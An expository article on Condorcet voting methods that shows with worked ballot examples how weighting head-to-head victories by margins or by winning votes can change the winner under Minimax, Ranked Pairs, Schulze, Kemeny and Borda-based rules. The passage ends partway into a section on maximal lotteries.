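# Margins or raw vote counts as the weights in a majority-preference graph

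## From ranked ballots to a graph of head-to-head results

In an election with ranked ballots, each voter lists the candidates in order of preference. Counting how many voters rank each of two candidates above the other shows how the two would have fared head-to-head. Condorcet methods, named after the French mathematician who set out the approach in 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, elect any candidate who wins all of these contests. Sometimes no candidate does because the results form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Many Condorcet methods then compare the strength of the victories, which can be measured by the number of voters on the winning side or by the margin, which is that number minus the number of voters on the losing side. The same ballots can produce different winners depending on the measure.

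### Complete and truncated ballots

A ballot is complete when the voter gives every candidate a separate place. Theorists call this a strong ordering, while a weak ordering allows ties. Miller (2015) explains in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that, in either case, the usual theory assumes each voter's preferences are transitive. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C therefore also prefers A to C, and no single ballot can contain a cycle.

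A truncated ballot ranks only some of the candidates. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023) notes that some jurisdictions require voters to rank everyone, while others accept a partial list. Many voters submit partial rankings where they are allowed to. Duricy (2023), in *Preferences on Ranked-Choice Ballots*, cites a list of 17 ranked-choice elections. In the election with the most complete ballots, voters ranked on average slightly above 80% of the candidates. Much of the theory of voting nevertheless assumes complete rankings. Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune (2024) set out to address this mismatch in *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections*.

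When a ballot leaves some candidates unranked, the usual reading puts them together in last place, level with one another and below everyone the voter did rank. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) adopts this reading, the "weak order model", on the grounds that it uses exactly the information the voters gave. It is still an interpretation, since a voter who leaves off two candidates may think them equally bad or may never have heard of either. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, accordingly treat indifference between two candidates separately from having no comparison to make. The distinction does not affect a head-to-head count, because in both cases the voter adds nothing to either side.

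### Counting pairs

Condorcet objected that plurality voting collects too little information. In a passage that Barnett (2021) translates in *The French Connection*, he points out that a voter who names A out of three candidates does not say whether they prefer B or C. A full ranking supplies that missing preference. A ranking of n candidates contains n(n − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, which is 3 for three candidates, 6 for four and 10 for five.

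A truncated ballot expresses fewer pairwise preferences than a complete one. Suppose there are four candidates and a voter ranks A first, C second, and stops. That voter has put A above C and both of them above B and D, which makes five of the six possible preferences, with none between B and D. A voter who ranks only A expresses three preferences and leaves the other three pairs unranked, which is the gap Condorcet complained about.

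The pairwise count N(x,y) is the number of voters who rank x strictly above y. If every voter ranks every candidate without ties, N(x,y) + N(y,x) equals the total number of voters for every pair. Ties and truncated ballots lower that sum, sometimes much more for one pair than for another.

Candidate x defeats candidate y when N(x,y) is greater than N(y,x). This test requires only a simple majority, whereas an absolute majority is more than half of the whole electorate. Miller points out that the two tests agree when no voter is indifferent or abstains. They can disagree when ballots are incomplete. For example, a candidate who wins a pair by 40 to 15 among 100 voters has a simple majority but is 11 votes short of an absolute one.

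There is a good argument for the simple test. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two candidates, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both candidates alike.
- A change of vote in a candidate's favor never hurts that candidate.
- Any single changed vote breaks a tie.

So there is little room to dispute who won a head-to-head contest, but there is room to dispute how strongly they won, and May's theorem does not help resolve that.

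### The majority graph and the Condorcet winner

The results fit in a simple drawing. Make each candidate a point, and draw an arrow from x to y whenever x beats y. Leave a pair unconnected if it ties. This is the majority graph. (Some authors point the arrows from loser to winner, so it pays to check.)

Condorcet worked through two elections with 60 voters each. They are useful to compare because they differ only in the voters' lower preferences. In both, 23 voters rank A first, 19 rank B first and 18 rank C first. Barnett's translation gives enough detail to reconstruct every ballot.

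| | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0 | 23 |
| A > C > B | 23 | 0 |
| B > A > C | 0 | 2 |
| B > C > A | 19 | 17 |
| C > A > B | 2 | 10 |
| C > B > A | 16 | 8 |
| **A against B** | 25–35 | 33–27 |
| **B against C** | 19–41 | 42–18 |
| **C against A** | 37–23 | 35–25 |

In the first election, C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is a Condorcet winner, and an election can have at most one. Plurality voting would have elected A, who loses to both rivals head to head, and put C last.

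A Condorcet winner may have no first preferences at all. In one of Miller's examples, with the candidates relettered, three voters submit A>D>B>C, B>D>C>A and C>D>A>B. D is nobody's favorite, yet D beats each of the others by two votes to one. A different pair of voters provides each of those victories, so no single group is "the majority" here.

### When the arrows form a cycle

In Condorcet's second election, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This cycle leaves the election without a Condorcet winner. It arises even though each of the 60 voters has a consistent ranking, because three different but overlapping majorities decide the three contests.

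Three voters are enough to produce one:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

Miller describes a 1953 theorem by McGarvey that any pattern of arrows can result from some set of ballots. The construction adds two voters for each arrow from x to y. Both rank x just above y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes cancel except on x and y. Cycles are rare in public elections, but Ding and colleagues show two council elections without a Condorcet winner, one in the Govan ward of Glasgow in 2007 and one in Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021.

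In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate has one victory and one defeat. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the graph unchanged, so any case for electing A from the arrows alone is an equally good case for B and for C. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, compared many Condorcet methods and found that those using only the direction of the arrows return all three candidates as winners in a three-way cycle.

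With four candidates, the arrows can sometimes narrow the field. In another of Miller's examples, again relettered, the ballots are A>B>C>D, B>C>D>A and C>D>A>B. A loop runs through all four candidates, but B and C beat two rivals each while A and D beat only one, so counting victories removes A and D and leaves B and C tied. D is in the loop even though all three voters prefer C to D. The majority graph shows the arrow from C to D the same way as the arrow from A to B, which one voter opposes.

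### Overriding the weakest defeat

The pairwise counts show the size of each victory, which the arrows alone leave out. In Condorcet's cycle, B beats C by 42 to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats B by 33 to 27. Whoever wins, a majority prefers some other candidate. Electing C overrides the 42 voters who prefer B, electing A overrides the 35 who prefer C, and electing B overrides the 33 who prefer A. If one of these majorities has to be overridden, the smallest seems the natural choice.

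Condorcet himself proposed this in 1785. When the three majority judgments contradict one another, he wrote, keep the two that are "most probable", which Brandt and colleagues interpret as the two with the largest majorities. He meant "probable" literally. Young (1990) explains in *Condorcet's theory of voting* that Condorcet believed one candidate really is the best choice for society and that voters sometimes misjudge which one. On that view, a voting rule should pick the candidate most likely to be best. If voters judge correctly more often than not, agreement among 42 of 60 voters is better evidence than agreement among 33. His proposal is clear for three candidates, but Brandt and colleagues find his outline for four or more too vague to interpret definitively.

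One can also defend the idea without supposing that elections have a correct answer. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, argue that a cycle shows the electorate to be incoherent, and that this should raise the threshold for one candidate to defeat another, but only enough to remove the incoherence. In Condorcet's second election, that means disregarding any victory by six votes or fewer, which removes A's victory over B. B still beats C and C still beats A, so B is the only undefeated candidate. A rule that declares a three-way tie whatever the counts ignores a distinction that the voters made.

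The simplest rule built on this idea is Minimax, which compares each candidate's strongest defeat and elects the candidate for whom that defeat is weakest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats and so always wins. In the 60-voter cycle, Minimax elects B. Ding and colleagues credit the rule to Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977). Kramer arrived at it through a theory of party competition in which rival parties, making successive proposals to win votes, gradually move toward the options that the rule selects. More elaborate rules such as Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method also compare the strengths of defeats, and they agree with Minimax when there are three candidates and all ballots are complete.

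Comparing the strengths of victories does not always resolve a cycle. In the three-voter cycle above, each victory is 2 to 1, so the three candidates remain tied. In a five-voter example from Brandt and colleagues, two voters rank A>B>C, one ranks B>C>A and two rank C>A>B. A beats B by 4 to 1, while B beats C and C beats A by 3 to 2 each. Minimax rules out B but leaves A and C tied. Such exact ties are unlikely in a large electorate, where one defeat is usually weaker than the others.

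The weakest victory stands out only if everyone agrees on what "weakest" means. With complete ballots, there is little room to disagree. If 60 voters rank every candidate and 33 prefer one candidate to another, the remaining 27 have the opposite preference, so a victory with more supporters also has fewer opponents and a bigger lead. Holliday and Pacuit assume complete rankings. They note that ties and truncated ballots would allow several other ways to measure a majority's strength, but leave those for other work.

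Suppose 100 voters, some of whom did not rank every candidate, produce a cycle that includes these two defeats. In the first, 60 voters prefer the winner and 40 prefer the loser. In the second, 40 prefer the winner, 15 prefer the loser, and 45 express no preference. The first winner has more supporters (60 against 40), but the second has a larger lead (25 votes against 20). To apply a rule that overrides the weakest defeat, we must first decide whether a 60–40 defeat is stronger or weaker than a 40–15 defeat, a comparison that did not arise in Condorcet's examples.

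## How counts, winning votes and margins weight the same graph

Both of those defeats occur in the following election, the standard example from here on. It has 100 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 45 | A |
| 40 | B > C > A |
| 15 | C > A > B |

The 45 voters in the top row put A above both rivals and express no preference between B and C. They and the 15 voters in the bottom row prefer A to B, so A beats B by 60 to 40. C beats A by 55 to 45. Only 55 voters compare B with C, and they prefer B by 40 to 15. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

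### Building the graph three ways

The most direct method is to write every pairwise count on the graph. Each pair of candidates has two counts, N(x,y) and N(y,x), so it gets two arrows in opposite directions. *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) uses such a graph, with an arrow for every ordered pair whose count is above zero. In the standard example, an arrow of weight 60 runs from A to B and one of weight 40 runs from B to A, and you have to compare the two weights to see that A won.

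The winning-votes graph keeps only the larger of the two counts. For each pair, erase the loser's arrow and leave the winner's number as it was:

W(x,y) = N(x,y) if N(x,y) > N(y,x), and 0 otherwise.

With winning votes as the weights, the arrow from A to B keeps its weight of 60. The arrow from B to A is removed, so the 40 votes for B no longer appear in the graph. If a pair ties, both arrows are removed.

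Margins come from subtracting one count from the other:

M(x,y) = N(x,y) − N(y,x).

Swapping the candidates changes only the sign of the margin, so M(y,x) = −M(x,y) and the table of margins is antisymmetric. The margin graph therefore needs only the positive entries. A tied pair has a margin of zero and gets no arrow.

| Ordered pair | Raw count | Winning votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 60 | 20 |
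| B over A | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| B over C | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| C over B | 15 | 0 | −25 |
| C over A | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| A over C | 45 | 0 | −10 |

The mathematician Douglas Woodall, in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (1997), calls the raw count x's "gross majority" over y and the margin its "net majority". *(Weighted) Majority Graphs*, a documentation page for the Python voting library pref_voting, describes a "support graph" that has one arrow per victory and labels it with both counts, such as (60, 40), so either weight can be calculated later.

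The winning-votes graph and the margin graph always have the same arrows, but in the standard example the two weightings rank them differently. B's victory over C is the strongest of the three by margin and the weakest by winning votes.

### Two winners from one set of ballots

That difference is enough to change the result under Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is weakest. Ding and colleagues give a formula for each version. The margin version elects the candidate x with the smallest value of

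max M(y,x), over all rivals y.

The winning-votes version elects the candidate with the smallest value of

max N(y,x), over those rivals y who beat x.

In a three-candidate cycle, that leaves one number per candidate to compare.

| Candidate | Defeat | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | by C, 55–45 | **10** | 55 |
| B | by A, 60–40 | 20 | 60 |
| C | by B, 40–15 | 25 | **40** |

With margins, Minimax overrides C's victory over A and elects A. With winning votes, it overrides B's victory over C and elects C.

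Electing A overrides the majority with the smallest margin, 55 voters who prefer C to A against 45 who prefer A to C. Electing C overrides the majority with the fewest voters, 40 who prefer B to C against 15 who prefer C to B.

The winning-votes formula considers only "those rivals y who beat x". Without this restriction, the rule would compare raw counts, including those from contests that x won, and a Condorcet winner could lose. Woodall describes a slightly different raw-count rule, which elects the candidate whose lowest count against any rival is highest. Suppose 45 voters rank only P, 30 rank Q above R and leave off P, and 25 rank R above Q and leave off P. Q beats P by 55 to 45 and R by 30 to 25, so Q is the Condorcet winner. But Q's lowest count is 30 and P's is 45, so the rule elects P, who loses to both rivals.

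Woodall is prepared to accept this. He proves that electing every Condorcet winner conflicts with several other properties he wants, and concludes that the requirement is undesirable when voters may submit truncated ballots. A method that elects every Condorcet winner has to treat victories and defeats differently, as both winning votes and margins do.

### Why complete ballots make the choice harmless

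If all n voters submit complete ballots, the two counts for any pair add up to n, so N(y,x) = n − N(x,y). Putting this into the definition of the margin gives

M(x,y) = N(x,y) − (n − N(x,y)) = 2N(x,y) − n.

Each margin is twice the winning votes minus n. Since n is the same for every pair, winning votes and margins rank the victories in the same order. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, the winning votes are 42, 35 and 33, and the margins are 24, 10 and 6. Any rule that uses the weights only to compare one victory with another must therefore give the same result with winning votes as with margins.

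The same algebra explains why margins from complete ballots are either all even or all odd, as the pref_voting documentation notes. Since 2N(x,y) is always even, each margin is even when n is even and odd when n is odd. The margins in the standard example are 20, 25 and 10, a mix of even and odd, so the margin graph alone shows that some voters did not rank everyone.

Complete ballots are more than the argument needs. For any ballots at all,

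M(x,y) = 2N(x,y) − t(x,y),

where t(x,y) is the pair turnout, the number of voters who express a preference between x and y. If every pair has the same turnout, the two weights still put the victories in the same order. A hundred blank ballots, for instance, would make no difference. The trouble starts when voters compare some pairs much more often than others.

Even then, the order changes only if the gap in turnout is large enough. A victory with more winning votes than another has a smaller margin only if it has even more extra opponents than extra supporters. A's victory over B has 20 more supporters than B's victory over C (60 compared with 40) but 25 more opponents (40 compared with 15), so it ranks higher by winning votes and lower by margin.

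A moderate number of truncated ballots may do no harm. Suppose 32 of the 45 voters who ranked only A had also ranked B and C, with 16 preferring each. B would then beat C by 56 to 31. The margin would still be 25, but B's 56 winning votes would now exceed the 55 for C's victory over A. Both versions of Minimax would elect A, even though 13 voters would still have ranked only A.

### Other measures of strength

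Winning votes and margins are two of many ways to turn a pair of counts into a strength. Markus Schulze, who devised the Schulze method, sets out four. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, calls N(x,y) the support for x's victory over y and N(y,x) the opposition. Besides the two weights above, he defines these:

- **Ratio** divides the support by the opposition, so a 40–15 victory has a strength of about 2.67 and a 60–40 victory has a strength of 1.5.
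- **Losing votes** ranks victories mainly by their opposition, and the fewer votes there are on the losing side, the stronger the victory.

*Defeat strength*, a page on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, also lists "relative margins", which divide the margin by the pair turnout. Relative margins rank victories in the same order as the ratio a/b as long as the losing side has some votes, because (a − b)/(a + b) rises whenever a/b rises.

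Schulze then argues that any sensible measure should meet a condition he calls positive responsiveness. A victory should become stronger if its support rises and its opposition does not, or if its opposition falls and its support does not. The simplest form of winning votes fails this test because it gives a 40–15 victory and a 40–30 victory the same weight. Schulze's version adds a tiebreaker, so that when two victories have equal support, the one with less opposition is stronger. The voting rule in *Поправка к Конституции* ("Amendment to the Constitution"), a document of the volunteer software project Debian, has the same tiebreaker.

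According to Schulze, all measures that meet the condition put the victories in the same order when ballots are complete. If one victory has more support than another, it also has less opposition, so the condition requires it to be the stronger one. If two victories have equal support, they also have equal opposition, so no measure based on these two numbers can separate them. The result covers margins, ratio, winning votes, losing votes and any other measure that meets the condition.

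The argument fails when ballots contain ties or are truncated, because one victory can then have both more support and more opposition than another. Positive responsiveness does not apply to such a pair. In the standard example, it still ranks A's 60–40 victory over B above C's 55–45 victory over A, since A's victory has more support and less opposition. But it does not determine how B's 40–15 victory over C compares with either.

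| Measure | Strongest | Middle | Weakest | Minimax elects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | B over C | A over B | C over A | A |
| Ratio | B over C | A over B | C over A | A |
| Losing votes | B over C | A over B | C over A | A |
| Winning votes | A over B | C over A | B over C | C |

Minimax therefore elects C if 40–15 is weaker than 55–45. If 40–15 is stronger, Minimax elects A, whether or not 40–15 also ranks above 60–40.

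The other three measures in this table do not always agree with one another. A 60–30 victory is stronger than a 10–3 victory by margin (30 against 7) but weaker by ratio (2 against about 3.3). Schulze's other two general conditions do not narrow the choice, because all four measures meet them. One requires the order of strengths to reverse when every ballot is reversed, and the other requires it to stay the same when every ballot is copied the same number of times.

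### Splitting ties

Tie splitting restores equal turnouts without asking the voters anything more. It counts each voter who ties x and y as half a vote for x and half a vote for y. In the standard example, this changes only the contest between B and C, where the 45 voters who ranked neither add 22.5 votes to each side, so B's 40–15 victory becomes 62.5–37.5.

The margin is still 25, because the extra votes cancel. The winning votes rise from 40 to 62.5, which makes this the strongest of the three victories instead of the weakest. C's 55–45 victory over A is now the weakest by either weight, so A also wins under winning votes.

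This happens in every election. Let N′(x,y) be the count after tie splitting. The number of voters who tie x and y is n − N(x,y) − N(y,x), and half of them go to each side:

N′(x,y) = N(x,y) + ½(n − N(x,y) − N(y,x)) = ½(n + M(x,y)).

The new count depends only on the margin and the number of voters, so ranking victories by winning votes after tie splitting gives the same order as ranking them by margin before it. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The incomplete case* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2009) derives the formula for the new count, with counts expressed as fractions of the electorate.

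*Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall 1994) reaches the same half votes by filling in truncated ballots. It defines the "symmetric completion" of a truncated ballot as all the ways of completing it, with equal weights that add up to one ballot. If a voter ranks two of five candidates, the other three can be ordered in six ways, each with a weight of one-sixth. Any two of the unranked candidates appear in one order in three of the completions and in the opposite order in the other three, so each receives half a vote against the other.

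Whether it is fair to count voters who leave two candidates unranked as evenly split between them depends on what those voters meant. In *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, Woodall (1996) considers 12 voters who rank only c. If they are indifferent between a and b, he sees little harm in treating them as six voters for c>a>b and six for c>b>a. It is different if they definitely do not want a or b, because each completed ballot then puts a candidate they reject in second place.

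Camps and colleagues similarly object that filling in a truncated ballot adds information that "might not be really meant by the voter". They usually give half a vote to each of two candidates whom a voter lists as equal, but nothing to either if the voter lists neither. B's victory over C in the standard example therefore stays at 40–15. It would be 62.5–37.5 if the 45 voters who listed neither had written B and C in joint second place. So the winning votes depend on whether voters write down their indifference or leave a blank, while the margin is 25 in both cases.

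The web page *"Winning votes" versus "margins"* points out that voters in a winning-votes election could also get the effect of margins by flipping a coin whenever they would otherwise mark two candidates equal. The match is only approximate, because the coin flips will rarely split evenly. If the 45 voters in the standard example each flipped a coin to order B and C, winning votes would elect A about 98% of the time.

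### The jump at a tie

Tie splitting also removes an abrupt change in the winning-votes weights. Suppose 99 voters express a preference between x and y, and they switch sides one at a time.

| Count, x–y | Winning votes, x over y | Winning votes, y over x | Margin of x over y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–48 | 51 | 0 | 3 |
| 50–49 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 49–50 | 0 | 50 | −1 |
| 48–51 | 0 | 51 | −3 |

If x beats y 50–49 and one voter switches from x to y, the winning-votes weight of x's victory drops from 50 to 0, and y gains a victory of weight 50. The margin of x over y changes from 1 to −1, the same change of 2 that any other such switch produces. If the voter had instead ranked x and y equally, the count would be 49–49 and the margin would be zero.

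The jump occurs because winning votes measure the size of the majority that the result overrides. If 50 voters beat 49 in a contest, the preference of the 50 has a weight of 50, and the preference of the 49 has a weight of zero because they are not a majority.

It causes a difficulty for Camps and colleagues, who want each candidate's score to change smoothly with the votes. They find that only margins are suitable among Schulze's four measures. By winning votes, the 40–15 victory is stronger than a 45–45 tie, as any victory is, but one extra vote turns that tie into a 46–45 victory, which is stronger than 40–15. Losing votes cause a similar jump at ties with low counts. A 10–10 tie is weaker than 40–15, but an 11–10 victory is stronger. The ratio jumps only where nobody has expressed a preference, since a single vote turns 0–0 into an infinitely strong 1–0 victory.

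Raw counts do not jump, and Camps and colleagues base the main version of their method on them. That version guarantees first place to a candidate only if more than half of all voters prefer that candidate to each rival. A 40 to 15 win among 100 voters does not meet that standard. They also offer a version based on margins, which does not need the higher threshold because, after tie splitting, a candidate has more than half the votes in a contest exactly when the margin is positive. But they say margins do not deal properly with incomplete ballots, because margins treat missing information as a tie.

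Exact ties do occur. In Debian's 2006 election for project leader, two of the eight options had 193½ votes each against one another, according to Camps and colleagues' tally of the 421 ballots. One more vote for either would have given it a victory weighted 194½ by winning votes and 1 by margin. The extra vote would not have changed the winner, because another candidate beat every rival.

An example by Juho Laatu, reported in *"Winning votes" versus "margins"*, shows how the jump can decide an election. One party runs A and B, and its 1,000 supporters all rank A>B. Another runs C and D, and its 1,000 supporters all rank C>D. Every contest between the parties is tied at 1,000 each, so A and C are undefeated. Now add one voter who ranks D>B. D beats A by 1,001 to 1,000, and B beats C by the same score. With winning votes, the worst defeats of A, B and C all weigh 1,001. D's only defeat, by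 C, weighs 1,000, so Minimax elects D even though D lost that contest by 1,000 to 1.

With margins, the extra vote makes A and C each lose one matchup by 1 vote, while D loses to C by 999. A and C remain tied for first place, and it would take 501 such voters to elect D.

The effect does not depend on the parties being perfectly balanced. If the first party has 1,010 supporters instead of 1,000, A beats everyone. Eleven extra voters who rank D>B are then enough for D to beat A by 1,011 to 1,010 and win the election under winning votes. Under margins, D would need 506 such voters.

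## How voting rules use the weights

Most of the examples so far use minimax, which needs only one number for each candidate. Other rules use more of the graph. Some of them ignore the weights. Others only compare the weights, so switching from margins to winning votes can change the result only if it changes the order of the defeats by strength. Rules that add the weights, or treat them as payoffs in a game, also depend on their sizes.

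Copeland's rule ignores the weights and elects the candidate who beats the most rivals. In the standard example, A, B and C each beat one rival, so all three tie under any weighting.

In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they require. His class C1 contains rules like Copeland's, which need only the directions of the arrows, and his class C2 contains rules that also need the arrows' weights. *Weighted tournament solutions* (Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, 2016) describes C2 rules as depending only on margins, while Ding and colleagues define the class by pairwise counts. The two descriptions agree for complete ballots, but when voters may leave candidates unranked, the definition by counts also includes the winning-votes version of Minimax, whose result cannot always be worked out from the margins.

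### Ranked Pairs

With four or more candidates, minimax can elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, gives an example with 27 voters in which Z loses to W, X and Y by 15 to 12 each. The other three form a cycle with larger defeats: W beats X by 18 to 9, X beats Y by 20 to 7, and Y beats W by 16 to 11. Minimax elects Z because each of the others has a worse defeat.

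Tideman proposed Ranked Pairs in the same paper. It builds a ranking of the candidates one defeat at a time:

1. List the defeats from strongest to weakest.
2. Lock in the strongest, which means that the final ranking must put its winner above its loser.
3. Go down the list and lock in each defeat, but skip any that would close a cycle with those already locked in.
4. Elect the candidate at the top of the resulting ranking.

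In the 27-voter example, this locks in X over Y and W over X, skips Y over W, and then locks in all three defeats of Z. W wins and Z finishes last.

The two weights give the three defeats in the standard example a different order:

| Step | Margins | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock B over C (25) | Lock A over B (60) |
| 2 | Lock A over B (20) | Lock C over A (55) |
| 3 | Skip C over A (10) | Skip B over C (40) |
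| **Final ranking** | **A > B > C** | **C > A > B** |

Ranked Pairs therefore elects A with margins and C with winning votes. Tideman's original version uses margins. He allowed voters to rank candidates as tied and worked from a table of the differences between the two counts for each pair.

When several defeats are equally strong, Tideman's method tries them in every possible order and declares a tie among the resulting winners. Whether defeats are equally strong can depend on the weight used. Defeats of 55–45 and 40–30 have the same margin but different winning votes, while defeats of 55–45 and 55–30 have the same winning votes but different margins.

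### The Schulze method

Schulze reports that more than 200 organizations use his method, which compares candidates through paths as well as directly. A path from x to y is a sequence of candidates that starts at x and ends at y, in which each candidate beats the next. The strength of a path is the smallest weight among its victories. x finishes ahead of y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. A candidate wins if no other candidate finishes ahead of them.

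With three candidates in a cycle, there is exactly one path in each direction between any two of them. One path is the direct victory, and the other goes through the third candidate.

| Path | Strength by margin | Strength by winning votes |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, direct | 20 | 60 |
| B to A, through C | 10 | 40 |
| B to C, direct | 25 | 40 |
| C to B, through A | 10 | 55 |
| C to A, direct | 10 | 55 |
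| A to C, through B | 20 | 40 |

C beats A directly, but A has a path to C through B. By margin, C's direct victory has a strength of 10. The links of A's path have margins of 20 and 25, so the path has a strength of 20. This is stronger than C's direct victory, and A finishes ahead of both rivals and wins. By winning votes, the links weigh 60 and 40, so the path has a strength of 40, which is less than the 55 of C's direct victory. C also has a stronger path to B than B has to C, so C wins.

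Schulze defines the method for any measure of strength, but the statutory wording that he proposes for organizations uses margins.

### Split Cycle and larger elections

Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle also removes weak defeats, but it treats each cycle separately, marking the defeat with the smallest margin. It then discards all the marked defeats and elects whoever has no defeats left. The standard example has one cycle, and C's victory over A has the smallest margin in it, so Split Cycle discards that victory and elects A.

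Holliday and Pacuit define Split Cycle with margins, but the code documented on pref_voting's *Margin Methods* page lets the user substitute another measure. With winning votes as the weights, Split Cycle discards B's victory over C and elects C.

All these rules agree with Minimax in the standard example, since each of them overrides the weakest defeat in a single cycle. An election with four candidates shows how they differ. In one of Schulze's examples, 21 voters submit complete ballots, with these results from strongest to weakest:

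| Defeat | Count | Ranked Pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over B | 19–2 | Lock | Keep |
| C over B | 15–6 | Lock | Keep |
| A over C | 14–7 | Lock | Keep |
| B over A | 13–8 | Skip | Discard |
| C over D | 12–9 | Lock | Discard |
| D over A | 11–10 | Skip | Discard |

Ranked Pairs elects A, with a final ranking of A > C > D > B. The Schulze method elects D. Although C beats D by 12 to 9, D has a path back to C through B and A, and the weakest link on that path, B's 13–8 victory over A, is stronger than C's victory over D. Split Cycle leaves both A and D undefeated and needs a tiebreaker.

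Holliday and Pacuit prove that every Schulze winner is also a Split Cycle winner when both rules use margins. In Split Cycle, x defeats y only if x beats y head to head by more than the strength of the strongest path from y back to x. The Schulze method can rank x ahead of y even if x did not beat y head to head.

Disagreements like this one seem to be uncommon. Schulze cites random simulations in which his method and Minimax agreed in almost 99% of cases. This disagreement also does not depend on the choice of weight, since all 21 ballots are complete.

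### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, scores every complete ranking of the candidates. A ranking gets N(x,y) points for each pair in which it places x above y, so its score is the number of voters' pairwise preferences that it matches. The rule elects the candidate at the top of the highest-scoring ranking. Tideman gives a version that adds margins instead of raw vote counts.

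The two versions always choose the same ranking, even if voters tie candidates or leave them off. Adding up M(x,y) = 2N(x,y) − t(x,y) over all the pairs in a ranking gives

score with margins = 2 × (score with counts) − T,

where T is the sum of the turnouts of all the pairs. Every ranking includes each pair exactly once, with one candidate or the other on top, and the turnout is the same either way. T is therefore the same for every ranking. In the standard example, it is 100 + 100 + 55 = 255.

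| Ranking | Raw counts | Margins | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | **145** | **35** | 100 |
| B > C > A | 135 | 15 | 95 |
| C > A > B | 130 | 5 | **115** |
| B > A > C | 125 | −5 | 40 |
| A > C > B | 120 | −15 | 60 |
| C > B > A | 110 | −35 | 55 |

Raw counts and margins put all six rankings in the same order, with A > B > C first. (For that ranking, the counts are 60 + 45 + 40 and the margins are 20 − 10 + 25.)

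The last column gives the scores from the winning-votes graph, where the best ranking is C > A > B. A > B > C scores 45 fewer points than it did with raw counts, because it places A above C and the graph omits the 45 votes for A over C. C > A > B loses only 15 points, for the omitted votes for C over B. The equivalence with margins thus depends on keeping the losing side's votes.

Without those votes, the results can differ even when every ballot is complete. Suppose 100 voters rank four candidates. P beats Q by 55 to 45, while R and S each beat P by 51 to 49. Q beats R, Q beats S, and R beats S, all by 60 to 40. The ranking P > Q > R > S overrides two defeats with a combined margin of 4. Q > R > S > P overrides only P's victory over Q, which has a margin of 10. Kemeny's rule with margins or raw counts therefore elects P. With winning votes, the first ranking overrides 51 + 51 = 102 votes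 and the second overrides 55, so Q wins. Each overridden defeat counts for more than 50 votes, however close the contest was, so a ranking that overrides two near-ties scores worse than one that overrides a single larger defeat.

### Borda totals

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival whom a voter ranks lower, so x's total is the sum of N(x,y) over all rivals y. The economist Duncan Black proposed an adjustment for ballots with ties, in which a candidate also loses one point for each rival ranked higher. Tideman points out that x's total is then the sum of x's margins.

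With complete ballots, the two totals rank the candidates in the same order. The pref_voting source code includes both calculations and describes them as "affinely equivalent", meaning that multiplying by one constant and adding another converts either total into the other.

That conversion can fail when voters tie candidates. Under Borda, a candidate's total with margins is twice the total with counts, minus the turnout in that candidate's contests. This turnout differs between candidates if voters compare some more often than others, so the two weights can produce different results. Kemeny's rule subtracts the same amount from every ranking, the total turnout across all pairs, so its result doesn't change.

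In the standard example, A wins whether the weights are counts or margins. The totals for A, B and C are 105, 80 and 70 by counts and 10, 5 and −15 by margins. The two weights give different winners in a smaller election where five voters rank B > A > C and three rank only A.

| Candidate | Total with counts | Turnout in the candidate's contests | Total with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 8 = **11** | 8 + 8 = 16 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
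| B | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 2 + 5 = **7** |
| C | 0 + 0 = 0 | 8 + 5 = 13 | −8 − 5 = −13 |

A wins with counts and B wins with margins. All eight voters compare A with both rivals, but only five compare B with C. The other three rank only A and have no preference between B and C, so with counts B can't earn points from them in that contest. With margins, these voters leave B's and C's totals from that contest unchanged, and the smaller number of voters comparing B with C no longer puts B at a disadvantage.

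The difference can be more serious for rules built on Borda totals. Nanson's rule eliminates every candidate with a below-average total, recalculates the totals for those who remain, and repeats. With margins, the average total is always zero. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so its total is always above average and Nanson's rule never eliminates it.

Counts give no such guarantee. Suppose 46 voters rank only D. The other 54 leave D off, with 29 ranking E > F and 25 ranking F > E. E beats D by 54 to 46 and F by 29 to 25, so E is the Condorcet winner. But with counts, the totals are 92 for D, 83 for E and 79 for F. E and F are both below the average of about 84.7, so Nanson's rule eliminates them in the first round and elects D, even though D loses to both. With margins, the totals are −16 for D, 12 for E and 4 for F, so the rule eliminates D first and then elects E.

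### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability of winning and then draws the winner at random. Fishburn proposed the rule in 1984. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) describe it as a game in which the table of margins sets the payoffs.

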